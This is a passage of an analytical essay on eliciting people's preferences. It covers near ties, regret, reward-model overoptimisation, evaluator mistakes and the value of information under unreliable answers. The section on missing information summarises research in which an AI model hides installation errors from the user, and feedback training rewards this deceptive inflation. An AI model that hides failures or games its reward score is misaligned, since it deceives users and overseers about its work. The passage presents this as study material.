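One way to act on the argument is to set a threshold. According to *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020), Bechhofer introduced one in 1954, defined as the smallest difference worth detecting. Statisticians usually call it δ (delta), and the gaps below it form the *indifference zone*. A typical procedure is guaranteed to pick the best alternative at least 95% of the time if that alternative beats all the others by at least δ. *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) explains that when alternatives have nearly the same average results, any of them is an acceptable selection.

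Without a threshold, no fixed number of measurements can support the guarantee, because the gap might always be too small to detect. But with a threshold, the guarantee applies only when the best option beats all the others by at least δ. Suppose δ is €50, two flats are within €5 of each other, and a third is €400 worse. The condition isn't met, so the procedure isn't guaranteed even to avoid the third flat. Some statisticians prefer to guarantee a "good selection", meaning any alternative within δ of the best. This better fits the idea that near ties don't matter much.

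Any threshold is still a little arbitrary, since a loss of €49 counts for nothing and a loss of €51 counts as a failure. *Expected opportunity cost*, which is the same as expected regret, avoids this by averaging the utility lost over all possible mistakes. Chick and colleagues add it to the cost of the measurements and look for the number of measurements that minimizes the total.

In their example, each measurement costs 1 and has a standard deviation of 100,000, and the aim is to learn whether an unknown option is better than a known one. Taking 416 measurements minimizes the worst-case total of measurement cost and expected loss. At the worst gap between the options, about 3,700, this procedure picks the wrong one 22.6% of the time, for an expected loss of about 830. Requiring 95% reliability at a gap of 2,000 would take about 6,760 measurements, which would cost more than three times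 the 2,000 lost by choosing wrongly.

The acceptable chance of a mistake isn't fixed in advance. If the system can stop at any time, it should require stronger evidence to stop early than to stop late, because the gap between two options could still be large after a few measurements, while a comparison that is still unsettled after hundreds is probably close. Likewise, the system shouldn't treat an unsettled pair as a near tie after asking someone two questions, but it often can after 20 questions about similar options.

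### One answer, many decisions

So far the answer has affected only the choice between the two options in the question, but systems that learn parameters use it much more widely.

Suppose a canteen manager values a kilo of beans at 1.02 kilos of rice. A purchasing system asks whether she would rather have 10 kilos of rice or 10 kilos of beans. The beans are worth 0.2 kilos of rice more to her, but she says "rice" by mistake. If the system buys her 10 kilos of rice and then discards her answer, she loses the equivalent of 0.2 kilos of rice.

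But the system has also wrongly learned that beans are worth no more than rice. A month later, a wholesaler offers 10,000 kilos of either for the same price. The system picks the rice, and the same mistake now costs her 200.

A defender of the argument can reply that 200 out of 10,200 is still only 2%, and that someone who doesn't mind losing 2% of a small order has no obvious reason to mind losing 2% of a big one. That is a fair point about her overall satisfaction, but it doesn't settle whether the system should ask another question, because answering takes her the same half-minute whatever the size of the order. If that half-minute is worth a kilo of rice to her, another question about the small order is a waste of time, but one about the big order could easily be worth asking. A system that calculates EVOI only for the small order will miss this difference.

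The 2% figure also assumes that the later choice is the same one-for-one trade. Suppose the system starts out treating every value from 0.5 to 1.5 kilos of rice as equally likely for a kilo of beans. After she says "rice", the average falls from 1 to 0.78 under the logistic model with γ = 1 per kilo. If the wholesaler now offers 10,000 kilos of rice or 12,500 kilos of beans, the system picks the rice. The beans are worth 12,750 kilos of rice to her, so she loses the equivalent of 2,750 kilos, or 22%.

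Even the right answer would have caused a similar problem. If she had said "beans", the average would have risen to 1.22, and the system would have chosen 8,500 kilos of beans over 10,000 kilos of rice, at a loss to her of 1,330. The system's estimate was almost right before it asked, and either answer moves it far from the true value. An "about equal" button would have helped her, as would another question or two with different amounts, but thinking harder about the question would not have.

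Repeated decisions work much like large ones. If the system orders 10 kilos a day for 1,000 days based on one wrong answer, the total loss is again 200. That is still 2% of everything ordered, but a single question could have prevented all of it. The percentage grows if the losses compound. Suppose a system manages someone's savings, and the better of two funds would leave her with 2% more at the end of each year. If the system always picks the other fund and reinvests everything, after 35 years she has half as much as she could have had.

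An attribute missing from the model can do more damage. Suppose the flat-hunter's w is 25, so on rent and commute alone flat B is better for her than flat A by €200 a month. But B faces a loud road, which bothers her as much as €190 in extra rent, and the system's model has no term for noise. B is really only €10 better for her, so she is almost as likely to say "A" as "B". If she says "A", the system infers that her w is probably 5. It then passes over a quiet flat with the same rent and commute as B, so a €10 mistake loses her €200 a month.

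In the first canteen example, a small gap meant that her exchange rate was close to one for one, so the wrong conclusion about it was only slightly wrong. Here the small gap comes from the noise, and her w is far from the break-even value of 15. The system could draw the same wrong conclusion even if she made no mistake, because "A" would be her correct answer if the noise bothered her as much as €210 in rent.

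### Searching far from the questions

An *optimiser*, a program that searches for whatever has the highest estimated score, can apply an answer much further outside the situation the question asked about. Suppose the purchasing system plans the canteen's food for a whole year and orders only rice, because it estimates that rice is slightly better value than beans. That estimate may be accurate to within 2% for swapping a few kilos in a mixed order, but it is useless for a kitchen with no beans.

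Developers run into this when they train a language model with a reward model, which can have a tiny average error and still lead to high regret. For example, a reward model might score 999 out of every 1,000 responses perfectly but give the top score to the remaining one, which is terrible. It would still put at least 99.8% of random pairs in the right order. If a system generates 10 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps a terrible one about 1% of the time. This rises to 63% with 1,000 responses and practically 100% with 10,000.

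*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch a *reward-model generalisation gap*. The reward model predicts preferences well for the responses people compared but badly for those the optimised model later produces. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) cite a result by Zhu and colleagues in which a system trained on the plain reward estimates can fail even though those estimates converge on the true rewards. A more pessimistic estimate works, as long as the comparisons cover the right options.

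Aouad and colleagues also ask how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. They measure optimisation by K, which is how far the trained model's responses may drift from those of the original model. With M comparisons, the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore allows only about 41% more improvement, and letting the model drift further than the data support could make it worse. The formula fitted the experiments closely, although a large reward model supplied the "true" preferences in place of people.

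In one construction from their proofs, people compare every pair in a set of responses once, with logistic mistakes, and the system picks the response that wins most often. It doesn't always pick the best one, but the expected shortfall shrinks to zero as the set grows. So mistakes on near ties do little harm among options that people have compared often enough. But in this model, the comparisons give no information about a response that nobody has compared with anything.

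*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example where the learned score is too high for two rare, poor outputs. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidates at first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, but the true reward then falls towards 0.10 as the number of candidates grows. Keeping the optimiser close to familiar outputs can also fail. When the score is instead too high for a common output, a much more restricted form of optimisation ends with a true reward of about 0.04.

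The same thing happens in real training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on language models trained to satisfy checklists of what a good answer should contain. On medical questions, a separate measure of quality peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600, while the score used for training kept rising to 72%.

Choosing from more candidates doesn't always increase regret. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026), an imperfect evaluator ranked control policies for simulated robots. When the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32, the regret from choosing the top-ranked policy rose from 0.047 to 0.083 for a walking robot but fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001 for a running one.

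It also matters which options the system gets wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates what happens when a reward model reverses the order of the best responses or of the worst ones. Errors among the best responses look harmless under light optimisation, but performance collapses when the optimisation is strong. Ranking the best responses correctly is enough to guide training well. If so, a system with a limited number of questions should use them on the better responses, including some fairly close pairs that it could safely ignore among the worse ones.

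None of these failures has to start with a mistake on a near tie, but they show that small errors on the options in the questions don't guarantee small losses on the options the system ends up choosing.

### When the whole ranking matters

Zhao and Jun object to using regret because some tasks need the full order of the options, not only the winner. That objection would also apply to ignoring near ties. But even when a system needs the full order, reversed pairs need not all be equally bad.

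Suppose six flats are worth €300, €298, €296, €100, €98 and €96 a month more to a user than her current one. System P ranks the first three above the last three but reverses the order within each group, so it gets 6 of the 15 pairs wrong. System Q swaps only the €296 and €100 flats, so it gets one pair wrong. Measured by correct pairs, Q is much better, with 93% to P's 60%.

Suppose that only two of the six flats are still available when she decides, and that every pair is equally likely. P's ranking costs her about €1 a month on average, and Q's about €13. If all six are available, Q's ranking leads her to the best flat and P's to one worth €4 less. Needing the whole ranking makes more decisions matter, but each mistake still costs only the difference in value between the two options.

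Reducing uncertainty is a sensible aim when a designer wants to count every pair equally, perhaps because nobody knows how large the gaps are. In *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) measured how well a system had learned a user's preferences by its *misclassification error*, which concerns wrong predictions of those preferences. In their simulations, choosing questions by information gain did about as well as choosing them to minimise this error directly, and took far less computing. But they assumed that users' mistakes in answering don't depend on the size of the gap, which makes near ties look easier to settle than they probably are.

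A reward model that orders every pair of responses correctly is neither necessary nor sufficient for training a good language model. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors in a reward model do no harm. If a response scores below the average for the language model's current responses, training will usually make it less likely, so its exact score hardly matters. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help, because the model might otherwise keep producing it and take a very long time to find anything better. Accuracy measures that weight each reversed pair by its likely harm usually predicted the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

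Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on very unlikely responses have little effect over a limited amount of training. The longer the training, the rarer the wrongly scored responses have to be for the guarantee to hold. The result is therefore compatible with the examples in which rare, terrible responses come to dominate.

A reward model can also order all the responses correctly and still be a poor guide, because the speed of learning depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow if the scores are too close together. Questions that only settle which of two nearly equal responses is better do little to establish the larger differences between scores.

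The order can matter even when the gap is small if the choice affects people other than the person answering the questions. Officials in Los Angeles who allocate scarce housing may see almost no difference between two applicants for the last available unit, so a mistake causes almost no loss by the officials' own utility function. But each applicant has a home at stake. The first premise covers only the loss to the person who answers the questions, and other people may have good reason to want the order right, or at least a fair way of breaking the tie.

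### A narrower argument

A wrong final choice between two nearly tied options is cheap for the person who made it. A wrong *answer* about them is cheap only if it doesn't lead the system to choose badly elsewhere. Its full cost is a sum over all the later decisions that it affects:

cost of a wrong answer = Σ [u(option chosen after the right answer) − u(option chosen after the wrong answer)]

If the system makes one choice between the two options in the question and discards the answer, the sum equals the gap. The sum was 1,000 times the gap for the wholesale order of rice and 20 times the gap for the quiet flat. It can even be negative. When the offer was 8,500 kilos, the manager's correct answer about beans would have led to a worse choice than her mistake.

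So decision-focused rules need a different justification for ignoring near ties. A system may skip a question if no likely answer would noticeably improve any of the decisions ahead. Many near ties meet this condition, especially near-copies in a one-off choice, and a system that calculates EVOI over all those decisions will skip them without a special rule. But it can't skip a question merely because its two options are close. The manager's choice between 10 kilos of rice and 10 kilos of beans looked trivial, but the next year's orders depended on it.

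Even a careful calculation of EVOI depends on the system's own model, so it can't reveal that an attribute is missing or that the scores are wrong for options unlike any that people have compared. Detecting those problems takes evidence that the model didn't generate. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking a reward model against comparisons held back from training and examining the responses with the most extreme scores. In the flat-hunter's case, the system could occasionally show her its top recommendation next to a flat it ranked much lower and ask which she prefers. Under the model, her answer should provide almost no information, but if she picks the lower-ranked flat, something is probably missing from the model.

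## When high-stakes questions are hard to judge

The case for ignoring near ties depends on people making most of their mistakes when the utility gap is small. If they also make mistakes when the gap is large, some of those mistakes will lose a lot of utility, and a rule that selects questions with large gaps may elicit them.

### Evidence that small gaps cause mistakes

In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) analysed several experiments in which people made quick choices for real money. In one, 39 people went through the same 138 problems twice, each time choosing between a sure amount and a gamble with equal chances of a gain and a loss. The researchers estimated how much each person disliked losses and worked out which gambles would leave that person indifferent. People took longest over those gambles and decided faster the further a gamble was from indifference.

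The slow choices were also less reliable. In the slower half, 80% of choices matched the person's estimated preferences, compared with 89% in the faster half. For choices between $25 now and a larger sum later, the figures were 71% and 79%. These comparisons are slightly circular, because the estimates come from the same choices. The repeated problems avoid this. When people later reversed a choice about a gamble, they had typically spent 2.36 seconds on it the first time, compared with 1.4 seconds when they later made the same choice again.

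*The formation of preference in risky choice* describes a similar pattern for pairs of lotteries, where people decided faster when the difference in average payout was bigger. The correlation between that difference and decision time was −0.8. Some current methods for choosing questions rely on the same idea. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that people are surer how to classify an item the farther it lies from the boundary between two classes. They found that people's ratings of words and photographs rose roughly in line with that distance.

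So the premise has good support for quick, simple choices, but Konovalov and Krajbich warn that their results may not extend to slower and more complex ones. Even in their data, one in nine of the fast choices about gambles went against the person's estimated preferences. In *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, Lee and Pezzulo (2026) note that choices become slower and less predictable when the options are close in value and when people are unsure how much each option is worth. That uncertainty doesn't necessarily shrink as the difference in value grows.

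### Conflicting attributes

A patient may have to choose between an operation that offers a better chance of a cure and a drug that lets her keep working. One could be far better for her, but she has to weigh a large advantage against a large disadvantage to find out which.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, built a model of this difficulty. In their model, the ease of a comparison depends on a ratio:

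utility gap / sum of the utility differences on each attribute, ignoring their signs

The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute, which economists call *dominance*. It falls towards zero as the advantages and disadvantages cancel out.

For a flat-hunter whose w is 25, flat B's shorter commute is worth €500 a month more than flat A's, and its rent is €300 higher. The gap is €200 and the attribute differences add up to €800, so the ratio is 0.25. If she instead compares flat A with an identical flat that costs €200 more, the gap is still €200, but the ratio is 1. The logistic model with γ = 0.01 gives her an 88% chance of naming the better flat in each case, which is hard to believe because nearly everyone would get the second question right.

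Shubatt and Yang give an example with three attributes that count equally. An option scoring (10, 7, 9) beats one scoring (3, 15, 5) by 3 points, but the differences on each attribute add up to 19, so the ratio is 3/19, or 0.16. An option scoring (3, 14, 9) also beats (3, 15, 5) by 3 points, but the differences add up to only 5, so the ratio is 0.6. The second comparison is easier because the options tie on the first attribute and differ by only 1 point on the second, which leaves less to add up.

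The researchers tested the model by asking people to choose phone plans for an imaginary customer. Each plan had two to four charges, such as a monthly fee and a price per gigabyte, and participants knew how much data the customer used. One plan was always cheaper overall, so the researchers could count mistakes directly. Each participant made 50 choices and saw 10 of the problems twice.

When one plan was close to dominating the other, people gave different answers to the same problem about 5% of the time. At the lowest ratios, they did so more than four times as often, and they also made more mistakes, took longer and felt less sure. These relationships stayed the same when the researchers controlled for the difference in cost between the plans, so small cost differences alone don't explain them.

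The same ratio, adapted to each kind of choice, also predicted inconsistency in other settings. For payments at different dates, the inconsistency rate again rose about fourfold from 5%. For lotteries, it rose from 16% to nearly 30% in a collection of more than a million decisions.

In the logistic model, the expected loss from choosing between two options can't exceed about 0.28/γ. In Shubatt and Yang's model, doubling every difference between two options doubles the gap in their values but leaves the ratio that determines the chance of a mistake unchanged. The expected loss therefore doubles too, and can grow without limit.

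As a rough estimate, people who give inconsistent answers 20% of the time are wrong about 11% of the time, if their mistakes are independent. Those mistakes would cost an average of €22 a month when the gap is €200, and €220 when it is €2,000.

The calculation extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The better phone plan was worth only $4.78 more on average, and someone choosing a home would presumably think harder and perhaps make a spreadsheet. On the other hand, the participants only had to do arithmetic, since the researchers had told them how much data the customer used. A patient also has to work out how much a month of normal life is worth to her, which she can't do with arithmetic.

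### Missing information

A person can have a clear preference and still name the worse option because she can't tell which one satisfies it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. These people often see only part of what the system did.

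In their main example, an assistant installs software by typing commands. If the installation fails, an error message appears, but the assistant can redirect the message so that the computer discards it. The user then sees a clean log. She can't tell whether the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, or something more innocent happened. If she tends to assume the best, her feedback rewards hiding errors.

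Lang and colleagues adapt the logistic model to this situation. The evaluator's choice still depends on the gap between utilities, but they are now the utilities she *expects*, given what she saw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 10 to her, a failure with a visible error −1, and a hidden failure −5, because she will discover it at a worse moment. After seeing a clean log, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the software works.

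| | Visible failure | Hidden failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | −1 | −5 | 4 in favour of the visible failure |
| Utility she expects | −1 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7 | 8 in favour of the hidden failure |

With γ = 1, she prefers the hidden failure more than 99.9% of the time. If her loss from a hidden failure were 20 instead of 5, the true gap would rise from 4 to 19, but she would still prefer the hidden failure 99% of the time. Her answers are quick, confident and consistent, so timing them or repeating the question would not reveal the mistake.

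Lang and colleagues also prove a general result for evaluators who always see the same thing when the same events occur. Suppose a system learns from unlimited comparisons to do whatever looks best to such an evaluator. If its behaviour isn't actually the best, it must appear to perform better than it does (*deceptive inflation*), give up some real performance to make a good impression (*overjustification*), or both. Filling the screen with unnecessary detail is an example of overjustification. The result depends on the evaluator not knowing how the system behaves. If she knew exactly how often it hid errors, and reasoned perfectly, her judgments would be right on average.

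People can also judge badly when they have all the information available so far. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes missing information from *misprediction*, where a person misjudges what will happen after her conversation with the system ends. For example, a tenant may be delighted with a clear answer about her contract, then find out at the end of the lease that the answer was wrong.

Recent experiments suggest that people miss many errors even when they could have found them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos after the researchers had planted errors in some of them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), people checked an automated judge's verdicts on long answers from AI search tools. In 27 of the cases where the two disagreed, the person turned out to be wrong,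 once because of a confusion about the year. (A developer of automated judges decided who was right, after talking to the person concerned, so this count may flatter the machine.)

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggests one reason for such mistakes. People who rated chatbot answers tended to treat density and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, so their feedback would reward overjustification.

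None of these three experiments measured whether people miss fewer errors when more is at stake, and in all of them people could at least read the answers or assessments they were judging. They would probably do worse on questions where the evidence is out of reach or hard to interpret. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a very high-stakes example, in which a reviewer has to decide how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another model is scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers don't want. If the reviewer misjudges this, any safety assessment that relies on the experiment could be invalid. Splitting a hard question into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier to judge, and experts may disagree about some of those too.

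### Unfamiliar options

Suppose a planning system asks a resident to choose between two transport networks unlike any in an existing city. One might suit her much better than the other, but her experience is a poor guide to which one.

Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a related problem in systems that learn to predict people's answers. If such a system asks about whatever is most ambiguous to it, it may ask "weird" questions instead of informative ones.

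The best-known example is an experiment that Eric Baum and Kevin Lang published in 1992. They wanted a program to learn to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as a 4 and a 7. Bary (2015) explains the method in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*. The program starts with one picture of each digit and gradually blends one into the other, so at some point the 4 turns into a 7. If a person can say which side of that point a picture lies on, each answer halves the remaining range, and ten answers locate the point to within about a thousandth of the full range.

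Baum and Lang expected people to make mistakes if they had to label a rapid series of blends, so they let each person scan through the blends with a mouse and click on the picture at the very edge of recognisability. This method did worse than three standard methods that learned from extra examples of real digits. It also did worse than a simple baseline that used no answers from people and placed the boundary halfway between the two starting pictures. It beat only a method that drew a boundary in a random direction through the halfway point.

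The human answers had therefore made the program worse than a sensible guess. Baum and Lang suggested that people could not answer the question competently. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that many of the pictures contained no recognisable symbol.

Although a critic could call these pictures near ties, since they were supposed to lie on the boundary between two digits, they were ambiguous in a different way from an untidy digit on an envelope. The person who wrote the envelope meant either a 4 or a 7, and a reader can guess which, but a blend has no intended digit to guess. The answers also had consequences far beyond the picture in question, because the program used them to sort every later digit.

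The experiment is still weak evidence about preferences, because it asked people to recognise digits and didn't vary the stakes. Bary objects that clicking on the edge of recognisability is an unnatural task, and that many other questions would have suited people better. The program also didn't use extra real examples, which it could have combined with the answers.

Made-up questions are tempting because they are efficient. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) proves that, for some simple classification problems, a learner that can invent its own examples needs exponentially fewer answers than one that must pick them from a collection. With invented examples, the number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so cutting the permitted error from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles it.

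That efficiency depends on who or what answers. In an earlier paper, *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang reported that learning from made-up questions worked well for complicated mathematical functions. Settles describes a robot that designed its own experiments on yeast, mixing unusual growth media to see which mutants would survive. Its materials cost a third of what they would have if it had always run the cheapest experiment next. Whether yeast grows in a mixture is a reliable answer even if the yeast has never been exposed to a similar one.

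### No settled preference

Some choices stay hard even when people have all the facts and plenty of time. A graduate may know a good deal about being a lawyer and being a musician and still be unable to say which she would prefer.

The philosopher Ruth Chang uses the *small-improvement test* in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) to argue that options like these two careers aren't tied. Suppose someone offers the graduate an extra €100 a year if she becomes a lawyer. Law with the bonus is clearly better for her than law without it, so if law and music had been exactly equal, law with the bonus would be better than music. But she is as torn as before, so the careers weren't equal.

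For the user whose w is 15, flats A and B really are tied, so taking €10 off A's rent makes A the better flat. She might not notice this, but anyone who knows her w can work it out.

Chang concludes that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. To show that such options can be comparable, she imagines a terrible painter, clearly worse as an artist than Mozart, who improves a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo. It would be odd if one of those small improvements made him impossible to compare with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

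Other philosophers think these cases involve nothing new, because the graduate may have a true preference without knowing what it is. Suppose her uncertainty about the utility gap between the two careers follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of €10,000 a year. The €100 bonus would raise the chance that law is better for her from 50% to 50.4%, which is too little to settle the matter. Chang replies that the test also works for comparing the tastes of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. If someone finds neither tastier, and a slightly better coffee doesn't change that, it is hard to see what fact about her own taste she could be missing.

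John Broome argued in "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997) that "better than" may be vague in such cases, as "bald" is for a man with some hair. Chang replies that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation without losing anything, but that settling a choice between careers that way seems to leave something out.

Whichever view is right, the careers aren't a near tie. If the graduate doesn't know her own preferences, one career is better for her by about €8,000 a year on average under that bell curve, so a wrong choice would be a serious loss. If her preferences are vague, some reasonable ways of making them precise strongly favour law and others strongly favour music. If the careers are on a par, there is no single utility gap between them and no true preference for her answer to match. A system that recorded the careers as equal would wrongly infer that a €100 difference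 should decide her choice.

Psychologists have a different reason to doubt that people have settled preferences. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's preferences between gambles could reverse depending on how the researcher asked. For example, most people choose a 94% chance of $4.75 over a 19% chance of $23.50, but put a higher price on the 19% chance, even though both gambles pay about $4.47 on average. Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences while answering.

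Shubatt and Yang think these people have stable preferences but find the long shot hard to compare with cash. As a result, when they choose from a list of prices, they tend to pick one near the middle, which is far too high for that gamble. The safer gamble is much more like cash, so they price it more accurately.

They tested this explanation with 151 people. When participants priced gambles in dollars, they valued the long shots more highly, as usual. Another group instead named the chance of winning $24 that would be as good as each gamble. Answering this way makes the long shots easier to assess and the safer gambles harder. This group valued the safer gambles more highly, which agreed with people's direct choices.

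This is good evidence that some preferences are stable and only appear unstable because the trade-off is difficult. It is weaker evidence about career choices, where the options have no average payout and thinking about the question may change people's priorities.

A system often can't tell from behaviour alone which problem it is facing. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment in which slower people made less consistent choices, as they would if they were often close to indifferent. But the paper suggests that some of them may have had no stable preference, so the extra time didn't resolve their ambivalence. A long pause could therefore mean either that the choice hardly matters to someone or that it matters a great deal.

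### Why valuable questions can be hard

Decision-focused rules select questions for large possible differences in utility, not for difficulty. In practice, this often means comparing the best option for one kind of user with the best option for another. Such a pair always involves a trade-off if everyone agrees which direction is better on each attribute. For example, if everyone prefers lower rent and a shorter commute, a flat that is both more expensive and farther away than another can't be best for anybody. The easiest comparisons, where one option dominates the other (as with flats A and D), are therefore worthless to the system.

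Larger differences between the flats make a question more valuable, but not necessarily easier. The table compares three pairs of flats where the cheaper one has the longer commute. As before, w is equally likely to be 5 or 25. The last three columns are for a user whose w is 25.

| Differences in rent and commute | EVOI without mistakes | Utility gap | Chance of a correct answer, logistic model | Shubatt and Yang's ratio |
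|---|---|---|---|---|
| €15 and 1 minute | €5 | €10 | 52% | 0.25 |
| €300 and 20 minutes | €100 | €200 | 88% | 0.25 |
| €900 and 60 minutes | €300 | €600 | 99.8% | 0.25 |

The two models' predictions differ most for the last pair, the one a decision-focused rule would choose. The logistic model predicts that it is by far the easiest question, while Shubatt and Yang's model predicts that it is as hard as the first. The actual difficulty may well be somewhere in between, but a designer who assumes the logistic model could badly overestimate how reliable the most important answers will be. The same doubt applies to Wilde and colleagues' finding that high-regret questions are easy.

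Options that differ on many attributes can be even harder to judge. Suppose two options differ by one unit of utility on each attribute, and each difference is equally likely to favour either option. With 4 attributes, the average gap is 1.5 units and the average ratio is 0.38. With 25 attributes, the average gap rises to 4 units while the average ratio falls to 0.16, so the choice matters more but is harder to judge. Huber and Zwerina's balanced survey questions, in which large differences cancel out, have the same problem.

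Unfamiliar options are less of a danger when the system has a fixed list of ordinary products, since by Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem it never needs to ask about anything else. But some systems design their own options, such as settings for a machine or plans for a city. If utility rises steadily with an attribute, the best design for each kind of user lies at the limit of what is possible, where few people have experience. Missing information can also lead a system to ask about options that are hard to judge. If it learns from people who can't see hidden failures, it ranks options with those failures higher and is more likely to ask about them next.

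These are only tendencies, and some option sets have valuable questions that are very easy to answer. For example, a caterer might be choosing whether to serve a guest lentil curry or chicken curry, with equal portions and prices. The lentil curry has a utility of 8 for everyone. The chicken curry has a utility of 10 for guests who eat meat and 0 for vegetarians, who make up 30% of the guests. Without asking, the caterer would serve lentils, since the chicken's average utility is only 7. Asking "lentil or chicken?" raises the expected utility from 8 to 9.4, and hardly any guest would need to think about it. The dishes differ on a single familiar attribute, so the ratio is 1 for everybody. But the caterer can't predict the answer, because guests disagree about whether meat is good or bad. *The formation of preference in risky choice* found that people picked the better lottery 97% of the time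 when it had both the larger prize and the higher chance of winning, and guests should choose between the curries at least as reliably.

The same question can also be easy for one person and hard for another. In the earlier example with four laptops, the most valuable question compared one with a fast processor and one with a long battery life. A video editor who cares only about speed can answer it easily by comparing the processors. A customer who gives battery life a weight of 0.6 and speed a weight of 0.4 has to weigh one against the other, and for her the ratio is only 0.2.

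## What unreliable answers do to each rule

EVOI can allow for questions that people answer badly, but only if the system knows how often they get them wrong.

### Discounting unreliable answers

Suppose option B is better than option A by 10 with probability 0.3, and worse by 10 otherwise. Without asking, the system chooses A. It could also ask the user which option she prefers. If her answer is right with probability r, following it gives an average gain over choosing A of:

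0.3 × r × 10 − 0.7 × (1 − r) × 10 = 10r − 7

The first term comes from users who prefer B and say so, and the second from users who prefer A but say "B" by mistake. A perfectly reliable answer is worth 3, one that is right 80% of the time is worth 1, and one that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing. Below 70%, following the answer does harm, so a system that knows r will ignore it and the EVOI is zero. At 60%, for instance, a user who says "B" has only a 39% chance of being better off with B.

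The threshold is 70% because the system was already 70% sure that A was better. Information gain has no such threshold, so an answer that is right 60% of the time still provides 0.02 bits.

### Overestimating reliability

Suppose users still answer correctly 60% of the time, but the system's response model sets the rate at 95%. The system then calculates an expected gain of 2.5 from asking. When a user says "B", it calculates an 89% chance that B is better for her and gives her B. Asking actually loses 1.0 on average (10 × 0.6 − 7 = −1.0). EVOI's guarantee that asking can't hurt on average doesn't apply, because the response model is wrong.

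The system can't detect the problem from one user's answer, but it might from many. It predicts that 32% of users will say "B", and 46% do. However, it could also account for the extra "B" answers by raising its estimate of how many people prefer B.

The harm grows with the size of the gap. If the gap were 100 instead of 10, the system would calculate an expected gain of 25 but would lose 10. The logistic model could therefore do harm by overestimating how reliable answers are when the gap is large.

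### The optimiser's curse

Having several questions to choose from can make things worse. Suppose the system could ask a second question, the same as the first except that the gap is 8 and users do answer correctly 95% of the time. Assuming 95% accuracy for both, the system values the first question at 2.5 and the second at 2.0. It asks the first and loses 1.0, when it could have asked the second and gained 2.0.

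*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem. When estimates contain errors, someone who picks the alternative with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose value she has overestimated. She should expect to be disappointed even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

For example, suppose every question is worth exactly the trouble of answering it, so its true net value is zero. If the system's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85 with three questions, about 2.5 with 100, and about 3.2 with 1,000. Real candidate questions often resemble one another, so their errors will be similar and the highest estimate should grow more slowly as questions are added. In a correction to some of their simulated figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that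 the disappointment is smaller when the true values are farther apart.

Their remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods before comparing them. In the simplest case, this moves each estimate towards the average for similar alternatives, and moves less precise estimates by a larger proportion. If the system moves every question's estimate by the same proportion, the order stays the same and it still asks the wrong question. It therefore needs an estimate of how precise each one is. For example, if it gave equal probability to the first question's reliability being 60% or 95%, it would use the average of 77.5%, value that question at 0.75 and ask the second one.

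### Experiments with the wrong model

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, simulated people deciding whether to accept gambles with one possible gain and one possible loss. A system chose each question from 200 gambles by information gain. It assumed that people follow expected utility theory, which weights each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people followed this theory, the system learned to predict their choices faster than with random questions.

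The researchers then simulated people who followed cumulative prospect theory, which usually describes such choices better because it allows for people distorting probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. After 100 questions, the system now predicted choices less accurately than if it had picked its questions at random.

A system that picks the most informative questions often concentrates on a few kinds, and the answers to those generalise well only if the model is right. Fitting a straight line to a curve has a similar problem. A line fitted to points from one end of the curve can be far off at the other end, while a line fitted to points spread along the whole curve is roughly right on average.

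A wrong model therefore does damage twice, when the system selects questions and when it interprets the answers, as Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*. The two errors can add up or partly cancel. Suppose the best possible version of the model scores an option 3 points too high. If the answers raise the estimate by another 2 points, the total error is 5, and if they lower it by 2, the error is 1.

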